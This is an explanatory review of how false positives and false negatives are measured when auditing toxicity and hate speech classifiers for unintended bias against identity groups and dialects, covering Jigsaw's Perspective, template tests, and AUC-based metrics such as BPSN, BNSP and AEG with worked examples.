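# False Negatives and False Positives in Measuring Unintended Bias in Toxicity and Hate Speech Classifiers

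## How toxicity classifiers make mistakes and what "unintended bias" means

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether people would find a text abusive. News sites, forums and social platforms use these classifiers to hide comments, queue them for human moderators or warn writers before they post. Researchers use them to measure online abuse and check the output of language models. All of them sometimes flag harmless text (a false positive, or wrongful flag) and let abusive text through (a false negative, or missed hate). Researchers call it unintended bias when a classifier works worse on texts about some groups than on texts about others. Research on this bias began with wrongful flags, and critics have since argued that its measures overlook missed hate.

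The field's fairly settled working definition of "toxic" comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, whose *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Hate speech is narrower and means abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. An insult about a stranger's driving is toxic, and it becomes hate speech when it blames the driver's ethnicity. The two are often conflated in practice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found studies of hate speech that measured toxicity instead, without mentioning the difference.

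### From text to score to decision

Developers train a classifier on text that people have already labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each of which human raters had marked as toxic or not. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the model can use any feature of the text that improves the match, including accidental ones. The trained model then gives new text a score, usually between 0 and 1.

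The usual way to turn the score into a decision is to set a threshold. In the notation of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), R is the score, t is the threshold and Ŷ is the decision. Ŷ = 1 (flag) if R > t, and Ŷ = 0 (let pass) otherwise. For example, the comment software described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* has a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software keeps it off the page and sends it to a human moderator.

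Customers choose the threshold more often than developers do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service that scores text for hate, insults and other categories, but AWS's *Score definitions* says that the score alone doesn't block anything. *How to select thresholds*, a guide for customers of the moderation company Unitary, recommends a lower threshold for those who consider missed abuse worse than wrongful flags.

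The same score can mean different things in different classifiers. Amazon's content score measures how strongly a text matches a category of harm, not how confident the model is. Jigsaw normalised its own classifier's scores against a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, a balance not found in real comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers have still routinely applied ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 to those scores, often without reporting the choice.

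### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 comments, 80 of them toxic. The share is realistic: Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, published a collection of 1.8 million comments from online forums, of which 8% were toxic by the raters' labels. The remaining numbers here are invented. At some threshold a classifier produces these counts:

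| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 60 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Harmless | 46 (false positives) | 874 (true negatives) | 920 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 46 of 920, or 5%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it misses, here 20 of 80, or 25%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches. Recall is one minus the FNR, or 75% here. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 60 of 106, or 57%.

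The same 46 mistakes account for both an FPR of 5%, which seems small, and a precision of only 57%. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by more than eleven to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful flags. Overall accuracy is a worse guide, since this classifier gets 93.4% of comments right and a program that flagged nothing would get 92%.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, even though the model stays the same. Suppose the site lowers the threshold and the classifier now catches 72 of the 80 toxic comments but also flags 138 harmless ones. The FNR falls from 25% to 10%, the FPR triples to 15%, and precision drops to 34%.

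Because these error rates depend on the threshold, many researchers prefer a measure that doesn't need one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The curve in the name plots recall against the false positive rate (FPR) at every threshold. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two classes perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

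The table above is consistent with any AUC from about 0.71 to 0.99. Its 80 toxic and 920 harmless comments form 73,600 toxic-harmless pairs. Each of the 60 caught comments scores higher than each of the 874 harmless ones that passed, so 52,440 pairs are in the right order. Each of the 20 missed comments scores lower than each of the 46 wrongly flagged ones, so 920 pairs are in the wrong order. The table doesn't show the order of the other 20,240 pairs.

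A good AUC does not guarantee a tolerable FPR or FNR at the threshold a site uses, which matters for the dispute about bias. Google's developers warn of this in *Fairness Indicators*, TensorFlow's guide to a tool for comparing a classifier's performance across groups. Borkan and colleagues nonetheless based their bias measures on AUC, computed on selected parts of the test data, because they wanted to describe the model's scores rather than its performance at one customer's threshold.

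### Three meanings of "group"

A text can be about a group, be written by a member of a group, or contain a word that names a group. Discussions of bias in classifiers often fail to distinguish between these. If a Black teenager tweets about the weather in African American English, the tweet is written by a member of a group, but it isn't about a group and contains no identity word. A comment on same-sex marriage is about gay people, whoever wrote it, even if it doesn't contain the word "gay".

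Dixon and colleagues started from the general idea that a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They explicitly narrowed this first to comments about some groups, then to comments containing particular identity terms, and drew up a list of 51 such terms. They narrowed it because people who test a comment classifier usually have only the text, with no demographic information about authors or readers.

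In this literature, the "subgroup" is the set of test texts that mention a given identity, and the "background" is the rest of the test texts. A word list misses texts that refer to the identity in other words. An attack on Muslims that uses no listed word goes into the background, and if the classifier fails to catch it, the error is not counted among those for texts that mention Muslims. Borkan and colleagues therefore had people read 450,000 comments and mark which identities each one mentioned, which picked up phrases such as "people who do not believe in any god".

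Tests built from identity words cannot detect bias based on who wrote a text, so measuring it requires other data. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and compared their predictions for tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. With all five sets, the classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for the African American English tweets.

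In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) distinguish lexical bias, where certain words raise the toxicity score, from dialectal bias, where certain ways of writing raise it. They also separate neutral words such as "Muslim", slurs reclaimed by the people they target, and ordinary swear words, because each kind misleads a classifier for a different reason. Their results also show a difference between dialect and author, since methods meant to reduce dialectal bias left the models as prone as before to rate tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors.

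### Bias in the model, unfairness in its use

Every toxicity classifier is biased by design, because it is meant to score toxic comments higher than harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues call a bias unintended when the model also discriminates by something it was not meant to, such as the gender of the people mentioned in a comment. They distinguish this from unfairness, by which they mean a harm that arises when someone uses the model.

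Their example is a model that gives high scores to comments containing the word "gay", whether or not they are toxic. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, the model makes it hard to discuss subjects where the word comes up, which is unfair to people who want to write about them. If a site holds all comments for review and starts with the highest scores, it publishes those same comments sooner, which is unfair to everyone else. If the site reviews comments in batches and releases each batch all at once, the bias may not harm any author.

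The effect of scores that are too low also depends on how a platform uses them. If it deletes comments automatically based on their scores, abuse of the affected group stays up. If moderators work down a list ranked by score, they reach that abuse last and may not reach it at all on a busy day. If moderators read every comment before publication, a low score does no harm.

The formal standard behind most of this work is equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed. Let Y be the true label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and A the group (0 or 1). A classifier satisfies equalised odds if

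P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

When y = 0, the equation compares harmless texts and requires the same FPR in both groups. When y = 1, it compares toxic texts and requires the same recall, and therefore the same FNR. A classifier with an FNR of 25% for both groups but an FPR of 5% for one and 15% for the other meets the second requirement but not the first.

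The condition requires only that error rates be equal across groups, so a perfect classifier meets it, but so does one that flags nothing and has an FNR of 100% for every group. The condition also assumes that the labels are reliable. Borkan and colleagues, who use a similar definition, acknowledge that this is a significant assumption.

Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the requirement for y = 1. Their examples were loans and university admissions, where Y = 1 is the outcome people want. In moderation, a flag is bad for the writer, so the term has come to be used in different ways. TensorFlow associates equal FPRs with equality of opportunity "for the negative class" and notes that the FPR is the usual choice in abuse detection. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application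 Bias*, use the term for equal recall in hate speech detection. "Equality of opportunity" in a paper may therefore refer to either false positives or false negatives.

A false positive harms the speaker, whose harmless comment is removed or held for review, while a false negative harms the targets of the abuse, who may read it, and others who see it go unanswered. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that false positives concentrated on one group can amount to systematic censorship, and that false negatives permit the abuse of minorities. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes the people affected by these errors as "silenced" and "unprotected" respectively, and argues that the same communities tend to be both. The paper calls this an inference, because the evidence on silencing comes mostly from varieties of English and the evidence on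 lack of protection mostly from languages with little training data.

### The classifiers in use in late 2026

The main kinds of toxicity classifier in wide use are fine-tuned models, commercial moderation services and prompted language models. Developers make a fine-tuned model by taking a language model trained on general text and training it further on labelled comments. The most used open one is Detoxify, which covers seven languages. Its developers trained it on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

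Commercial moderation services keep the model on the company's servers and return scores. Amazon and Unitary sell such services, and OpenAI offers a free one with thirteen fixed categories. Outsiders can measure these services' errors but can seldom trace the causes, and the company may change the model at any time.

Prompted language models are given the definition of harm as an instruction. Some are general chat models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for a widely used forum program, a reply to a question about Jigsaw's tool recommends a feature that lets each community give a language model its own rules. Others are guard models, which developers have trained specifically for moderation, so they overlap with fine-tuned models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text. Newer guard models reportedly cover many languages, up to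 119 for Qwen3Guard. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar.

A prompted model that answers only "yes" or "no" has an FPR and an FNR but no threshold to adjust. Computing an AUC requires a graded output, such as the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

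Much of the early research on unintended bias concerned Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 and let publishers and researchers use free of charge. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of service at 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who must move elsewhere. Jigsaw's stated reason is that demand for a standalone tool has shrunk as AI has advanced. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026.

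Perspective's closure affects how to read older results, because Jigsaw retrained the model over the years, sometimes without announcing it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A published error rate for Perspective therefore describes the version the researchers queried. Hartmann and colleagues have released the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so later researchers can still check some comparisons, but only on those texts.

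## The case for measuring wrongful flags

Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw called this "false positive bias", and later research followed their approach to measuring and reducing it. Those who prioritize measuring wrongful flags argue that the error is a predictable result of how classifiers learn, and that it harms the people moderation is supposed to help.

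### How a classifier learns the shortcut

The cause was in the training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Dixon and colleagues found similar imbalances for "queer" (0.3% against 0.06%) and "homosexual" (0.8% against 0.2%), and a smaller one for "Muslim" (0.2% against 0.1%). "Feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than in comments overall.

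Bayes' rule converts these figures into the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic. In a held-out sample of the same Wikipedia comments, 9.6% were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

A program that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic, based on that word alone, would be right more often than not. Among comments containing "Muslim", 19% are toxic, about twice the average.

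The classifier was a neural network that could take neighbouring words into account, so it could have learned to tell "I am a gay man" from an insult. But training corrects a model only for mistakes on the training comments, and by the figures above, only about 640 of the 127,820 comments contained "gay". About 270 of those were harmless. With so few counterexamples, the model could treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and still make few mistakes in training. Plain statements of identity are also short, as toxic comments tend to be, which probably added to the problem.

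### A test built from templates

Ordinary comments are a poor test of whether an identity word itself causes wrongful flags. Comments that mention gay people also differ in topic and tone from comments that mention Canadians, so a difference in error rates could have several causes. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates with a blank and filled it with each of their 51 identity terms. One harmless template produces "I am a deaf person, ask me anything", and one toxic template produces "Deaf people are gross and universally terrible". The full set has about 77,000 sentences, roughly 1,500 for each term, and half are toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if a model flags the harmless ones more often with "gay" than with "Canadian", the word must be the reason.

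To summarise the results they defined two measures, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the error rates on the whole template set, FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on the sentences containing the term t, and the sum runs over all the terms. Suppose there are three terms, with equal numbers of sentences and FPRs of 30%, 8% and 4%. The overall FPR is 14%, the gaps are 16, 6 and 10 percentage points, and FPED is 0.32. If all three terms had an FPR of 30%, FPED would be zero. Like equalised odds, which inspired them, the two measures do not reflect how high the error rates are. Gaps in either direction also count the same, so a term that the model flags unusually rarely adds to FPED just as one that it flags too often does.

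Dixon and colleagues set the threshold at the score where the FPR and FNR were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments. In the same paper, they introduced pinned AUC, a measure that needs no threshold and was a forerunner of the later AUC metrics.

### Adding harmless examples

If a shortage of harmless examples caused the bias, adding more should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, all containing the affected terms. They treated the passages as non-toxic because they assumed that text from published articles was harmless, and when they had 1,000 of them labelled, 99.5% were non-toxic. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic comments down to the average, separately for short and long comments.

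The experiment compared a baseline model, a model trained with the targeted additions, and a control model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages instead. The control shows whether any extra article text would have the same effect. Each model was trained ten times because training involves chance.

| | Baseline | Random control | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
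| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

FPED fell by 29% and FNED by 16%, though considerable bias remained. The random additions reduced neither. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The published FPED totals are above 51, the maximum for one model tested on 51 terms, so the published figures presumably add up all ten runs. If so, the average gap between a term's FPR and the overall FPR shrank from 14.5 percentage points to 10.4, and the average gap in FNR from 7.2 points to 6.0.

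The founding study of wrongful flags also measured missed toxicity, using a formula (FNED) of the same form as the one for wrongful flags. Dixon and colleagues wrote that their remedy was aimed specifically at false positives, and all the text they added to the training data was harmless. They then checked FNED and concluded that the remedy had not created a new bias.

That check was weaker than it looks. A model that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity gives higher scores to toxic sentences containing the word as well as harmless ones, so it probably misses fewer toxic sentences about gay people than about others. If retraining lowers all those scores, the FNR for "gay" rises towards the average and FNED falls, even though more abuse of gay people gets through. A fall in FNED alone therefore doesn't show that the model has improved. The toxic templates printed in the paper are also blatant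 ("I hate all" followed by the group), so results on them are weak evidence of how well a classifier detects less obvious hate.

### Wrongful flags without identity words

Dialect can also cause wrongful flags. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English (AAE) can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

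Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and found that tweets likely to be in African American English (AAE) were more often labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (English with vocabulary typical of white users). Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second flagged 26.0% of those in AAE as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

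Misses followed the opposite pattern. The first classifier missed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English but only 1.1% of those in AAE. Summaries of the study usually report the high FPR for AAE but omit this result.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) cites the 46% figure as the level that the FPR for AAE can reach, but its own results give reasons for caution. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. The data also has three classes (hate speech, offensive and neither), so a hateful tweet that the classifier called merely offensive apparently counts as a false positive for "offensive". When Xia and colleagues trained a model of the same design on the same data, they got 38%. On the larger collection, which is a better basis, their figure for AAE tweets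 wrongly called abusive was 21%. They also point out that the true FPR could be higher than the measured one, because if annotators wrongly label harmless AAE tweets as toxic, a classifier that flags those tweets is marked correct.

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about a tweet's dialect or its author's race changes how annotators rate it. They asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. Without further information, workers judged in 42.5% of ratings that a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. The share was 33.1% when the task stated the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Part of the bias was therefore already in the labels, and adding harmless examples of identity words wouldn't remove it. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues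 acknowledge that some may have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Davidson and colleagues found some large disparities with their five classifiers. One classifier labelled 17% of tweets in black-aligned English as offensive, against 6.5% in white-aligned English, and another labelled 18% as abusive, against 8%. These are rates of flagging, not FPRs, because nobody had labelled the test tweets as abusive or harmless, so the gaps could partly reflect real differences in how often the two groups of tweets contain abuse. To reduce that possibility, Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets containing the same offensive word. Most of the gaps narrowed and a few reversed, but one classifier still labelled black-aligned tweets with a common sexist insult as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned tweets with the same insult.

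### Twitter's audit of its own model

The studies discussed so far examined classifiers that researchers had trained themselves, or tools open to the public. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022), Twitter's staff audited a model in use on the platform. The model scored tweets for "marginal abuse", meaning content that was unpleasant but broke no rule. Twitter stopped recommending high-scoring tweets to people who didn't follow the author. It also used the scores to rank replies and to ask users to reconsider a post, but not to delete tweets.

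Dixon and colleagues had chosen their identity terms by hand. Yee and colleagues worried that auditors who did this would overlook groups they had not thought of, so they looked for terms in the model's past mistakes instead. They took tweets that human annotators had judged, found those that the model had wrongly flagged, and trained a second, simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether the first model would wrongly flag it. Then they read through the 350 words, out of 6,313, that most strongly predicted a wrongful flag.

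Many were identity terms already on researchers' lists, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf". Others were insults that the targeted groups had reclaimed, and swear words used for emphasis or as part of AAE grammar. "Racist" and "privileged" also appeared, which suggests the model was penalising counterspeech, in which people object to prejudice. Countries, politicians and political parties made up much of the rest.

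To reduce the bias, Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 tweets containing selected keywords to a training set of about 515,000. They drew the tweets at random, so most were harmless. They then used an AUC to measure how well the model separated harmless tweets containing each keyword from abusive tweets without it. The gap between the best and worst keywords narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264. In the opposite comparison, between abusive tweets with the keyword and harmless tweets without it, the gap narrowed from 0.110 to 0.098. Yee and colleagues called the gains in fairness "minimal". They found no property of the data that explained why results improved for some keywords and worsened for others.

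Twitter's staff measured both kinds of error, but only for words chosen because they predicted wrongful flags. That may be partly why the false-negative gaps were smaller. The selection would have left out a word that appears often in abuse the model misses but seldom in harmless tweets it flags.

### What later tests have found

The models in these early studies are obsolete, but newer systems still make the same error. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five moderation systems on more than 560,000 texts, including Dixon and colleagues' templates. They divided the FPR for texts about a group by the FPR for all texts, so 1 means equal treatment. For services that return scores, they compared median scores on harmless text instead.

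On the templates, the ratio for LGBT terms was 3.6 for both Perspective's scores and the flags from OpenAI's moderation service. OpenAI had trained its model on similar templates, and its ratio for most other groups was close to zero. A developer can apparently train a model to pass this kind of test for many identities without fixing the original example. On the wider collection of online comments, Perspective did fairly well. Its highest ratio was 1.58, again for LGBT content. Most of the other systems had ratios of 2 or 3 for at least one group. Some of the highest ratios were for texts about white people or men, so high ratios aren't limited to minority groups.

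Dialect bias has also persisted. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) reported it in both Perspective and Detoxify, with controls for grammar and meaning. The data were tweets, YouTube data and transcribed interviews.

Newer guard models still confuse harmless text with hate when the two look alike. Sabadin and colleagues ran three of them on 973 harmless English sentences that share words or phrasing with hate speech, such as quotations of abuse by people condemning it. The models flagged between 26% and 61% of them. These sentences are deliberately difficult, and the models are designed to screen requests to chatbots, so the rates don't show how often the models would flag ordinary comments. All three authors have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting online harm.

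Wrongful flags can spread when developers use a classifier to build other systems. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes a language model whose developers had used Perspective to remove toxic text from its training data. Among the outputs that Perspective still flagged, 30.2% contained the word "gay". For a model trained on unfiltered data, the share was 4.1%, and 0.7% of all that model's outputs contained the word. This suggests that filtering had left identity mentions as a much larger share of the outputs Perspective flagged. One of the paper's authors read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be wrongly flagged, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, though this is a rough estimate from one reader.

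### The moral argument

Researchers who give priority to wrongful flags object to them mainly because they harm the people the system is supposed to help. Minorities are frequent targets of online abuse, which is a large part of why these classifiers exist. Yee and colleagues write that over-penalisation "risks hurting the very communities content governance is meant to protect". Sap and colleagues warn that automated removal may further suppress "already-marginalized voices".

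Wrongful flags can lead platforms to delete a group's posts or show them to fewer people. Yee and colleagues describe how reduced visibility gives the group less say in public conversation and its members fewer new followers. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a classifier scored the accounts of many prominent drag queens in the United States as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults partly to practice coping with hostility, and the classifier scored these insults as toxic.

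Proebsting and colleagues take the argument furthest by measuring only wrongful flags. They call this a "freedom of speech" goal and ask whose stories AI writing tools will refuse to tell, though they recognise that too little moderation can also drive marginalised users from a platform. Davidson and colleagues warn that a platform may punish the victims of abuse, but they also worry that a classifier will miss abuse of the same groups. In their argument, concern for the people a classifier should protect is a reason to measure both errors.

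## The case for ranking metrics that cover both errors

FPED and FNED together cover both errors, but each describes a model at a single threshold. Suppose a model scores toxic comments about one group between 0.55 and 0.75, and all other toxic comments above 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the FNR is zero for every group. At 0.8, the default in Coral's comment software, the model misses every toxic comment about that group and none of the others. An auditor who tested at 0.5 would tell a site that uses 0.8 that the model has no bias. A site that uses the scores only to sort its moderation queue has no threshold, so neither metric describes how the model performs there.

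Borkan and colleagues therefore measure bias in the scores themselves, mostly with AUCs. If harmless comments about one group score higher than toxic comments about other subjects, any single threshold will either flag some of the harmless comments or miss some of the toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues leave the question of how to choose a good threshold to later research.

### Why pinned AUC failed

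The simplest ranking metric for a group is the AUC on the texts that mention it, but a badly biased model can do perfectly on that. If a model added 0.3 to the score of every comment containing "gay", those comments would stay in the same order among themselves and their AUC would not change. The pinned AUC of Dixon and colleagues can catch such shifts. To compute it, researchers mix texts that mention a group (G) with an equally large random sample of the whole test set (D) and calculate one AUC for the mixture:

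pinned AUC = AUC(G + D)

In the example, harmless comments with inflated scores would now rank above some toxic comments from the general sample, and the AUC would fall.

The same team later recommended other metrics in place of pinned AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that pinned AUC changes with the share of toxic texts in each group, even when the model stays the same. They randomly removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set described earlier, which has 1,514 sentences with that word. This raised pinned AUC for "gay" in the first version of Perspective from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 random removals, which made the model look less biased.

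The reason is that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four other AUCs. With a plus sign for toxic texts and a minus sign for harmless ones,

pinned AUC = w₁ AUC(D⁻ + D⁺) + w₂ AUC(G⁻ + G⁺) + w₃ AUC(D⁻ + G⁺) + w₄ AUC(G⁻ + D⁺)

Each weight is that kind of pair's share of all toxic-harmless pairs. If half the texts in each sample are toxic, each weight is 25%. The last AUC reflects wrongful flags. For "gay" it was 0.57, by far the lowest of the three AUCs that involve the group. Removing half the harmless sentences cuts the last AUC's weight to 17% and raises the weight of the third AUC, which was close to perfect, to 34%.

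This would be a serious flaw with real comments, because pinned AUC would be least sensitive to wrongful flags for groups that attract a lot of abuse. In Borkan and colleagues' collection of forum comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. The formula above would give wrongful flags a weight of 17% for comments that mention men and 10% for comments that mention gay or lesbian people.

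### Separate metrics for each error

Borkan and colleagues report the three AUCs that involve the group separately. In their version D is the background, so it no longer includes any texts that mention the group:

Subgroup AUC = AUC(G⁻ + G⁺)

BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + G⁻)

BNSP AUC = AUC(D⁻ + G⁺)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic. A low Subgroup AUC means that the model has trouble telling toxic from harmless texts about the group. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless texts about the group often score higher than toxic texts about other subjects, which leads to false positives at many thresholds. A low BNSP AUC means that toxic texts about the group often score lower than harmless texts about other subjects, which leads to false negatives. A group's share of toxic texts doesn't distort these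 metrics, because none of them mixes texts about the group with other texts within the toxic or harmless class.

The remaining two metrics compare texts of the same class. If R is the score,

Positive AEG = ½ − P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ), for random i from D⁺ and j from G⁺

Negative AEG = ½ − P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ), for random i from D⁻ and j from G⁻

AEG stands for average equality gap, because it averages the gap in error rates between group and background over all thresholds. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the class of text, and both metrics can range from −0.5 to 0.5. A value above zero means that texts about the group tend to score higher than background texts of the same class. A negative AEG above zero therefore warns of wrongful flags, and a positive AEG below zero warns of missed hate. (Borkan and colleagues also express the positive AEG as an integral, but as printed it has the opposite sign to their results.)

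An invented example with eight comments shows how the five values are calculated:

| | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Subgroup | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.95 |

Both toxic subgroup comments score higher than every harmless comment in the subgroup and the background, so Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. BPSN AUC is 0.75 because one of its four pairs is in the wrong order, with the harmless subgroup comment at 0.7 scoring higher than the toxic background comment at 0.6. Every harmless subgroup comment scores higher than every harmless background comment, which gives a negative AEG of 0.5. A toxic background comment scores higher than a toxic subgroup comment in one of four pairs, so the positive AEG is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The BPSN AUC and both AEGs point to harmless subgroup comments being wrongly flagged.

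The AEGs can be nonzero even when every toxic text scores above every harmless one. In the example at the start of this section, where toxic comments about one group scored between 0.55 and 0.75, the positive AEG is −0.5, although all three AUCs could be perfect. An AEG of zero is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The positive AEG is zero if the group and the background have the same recall at every threshold, but a value of zero guarantees only that their recall is equal at some threshold.

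### What the metrics register in simulations

Borkan and colleagues tested the metrics on simulated scores, where they knew which bias was present. In each case they changed the scores for a subgroup in a particular way:

| Simulated subgroup scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG | Positive AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
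| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much too high, with more toxic texts | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and harmless poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | about 0 | about 0 |

When a classifier scores texts about a subgroup much too high, a threshold that suits the background flags many harmless ones, and BPSN AUC falls to 0.76. When it scores them much too low, the same kind of threshold misses many toxic ones, and BNSP AUC falls to 0.77. AUC-based bias metrics can therefore capture both false positives and false negatives, and here they do so almost equally. Subgroup AUC is perfect in both cases, so it isn't enough by itself.

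Adding toxic texts to the subgroup leaves every value unchanged, whereas it would have raised pinned AUC. When separation is poor, harmless texts score too high and toxic texts too low, so the two AEGs have opposite signs, while BPSN and BNSP AUC barely change.

None of the five metrics detects a wider spread of scores if the scores of toxic and harmless texts don't overlap. Borkan and colleagues say that whether this wider spread is a harmful bias depends on how people use the scores, and that anyone who considers it harmful needs more sensitive metrics.

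### Two versions of Perspective

The team then applied the suite to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. Between them, Jigsaw had added harmless training examples in the way Dixon and colleagues had proposed. On the template sentences, the team published results for the 20 identity terms on which the model did worst, including these:

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | BNSP AUC, version 1 | BNSP AUC, version 6 |
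|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| lgbtq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In version 1, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than chance. A harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. Version 6 ranked 91% of such pairs correctly. BNSP AUC was at least 0.94 for every listed term in version 1 and at least 0.98 in version 6, so toxic sentences about any of these groups rarely scored lower than harmless sentences about others.

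The AEGs show how much of the original bias remained. For "gay", BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but the negative AEG only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with the word still scored higher than other harmless sentences in about 97% of pairs. Retraining had lowered their scores enough to put most of them below toxic sentences, but not to the level of other harmless sentences. The bias for "straight" was milder and in the other direction. Toxic sentences containing it tended to score lower than other toxic sentences, with a positive AEG of −0.18 in version 1 and −0.21 in version 6.

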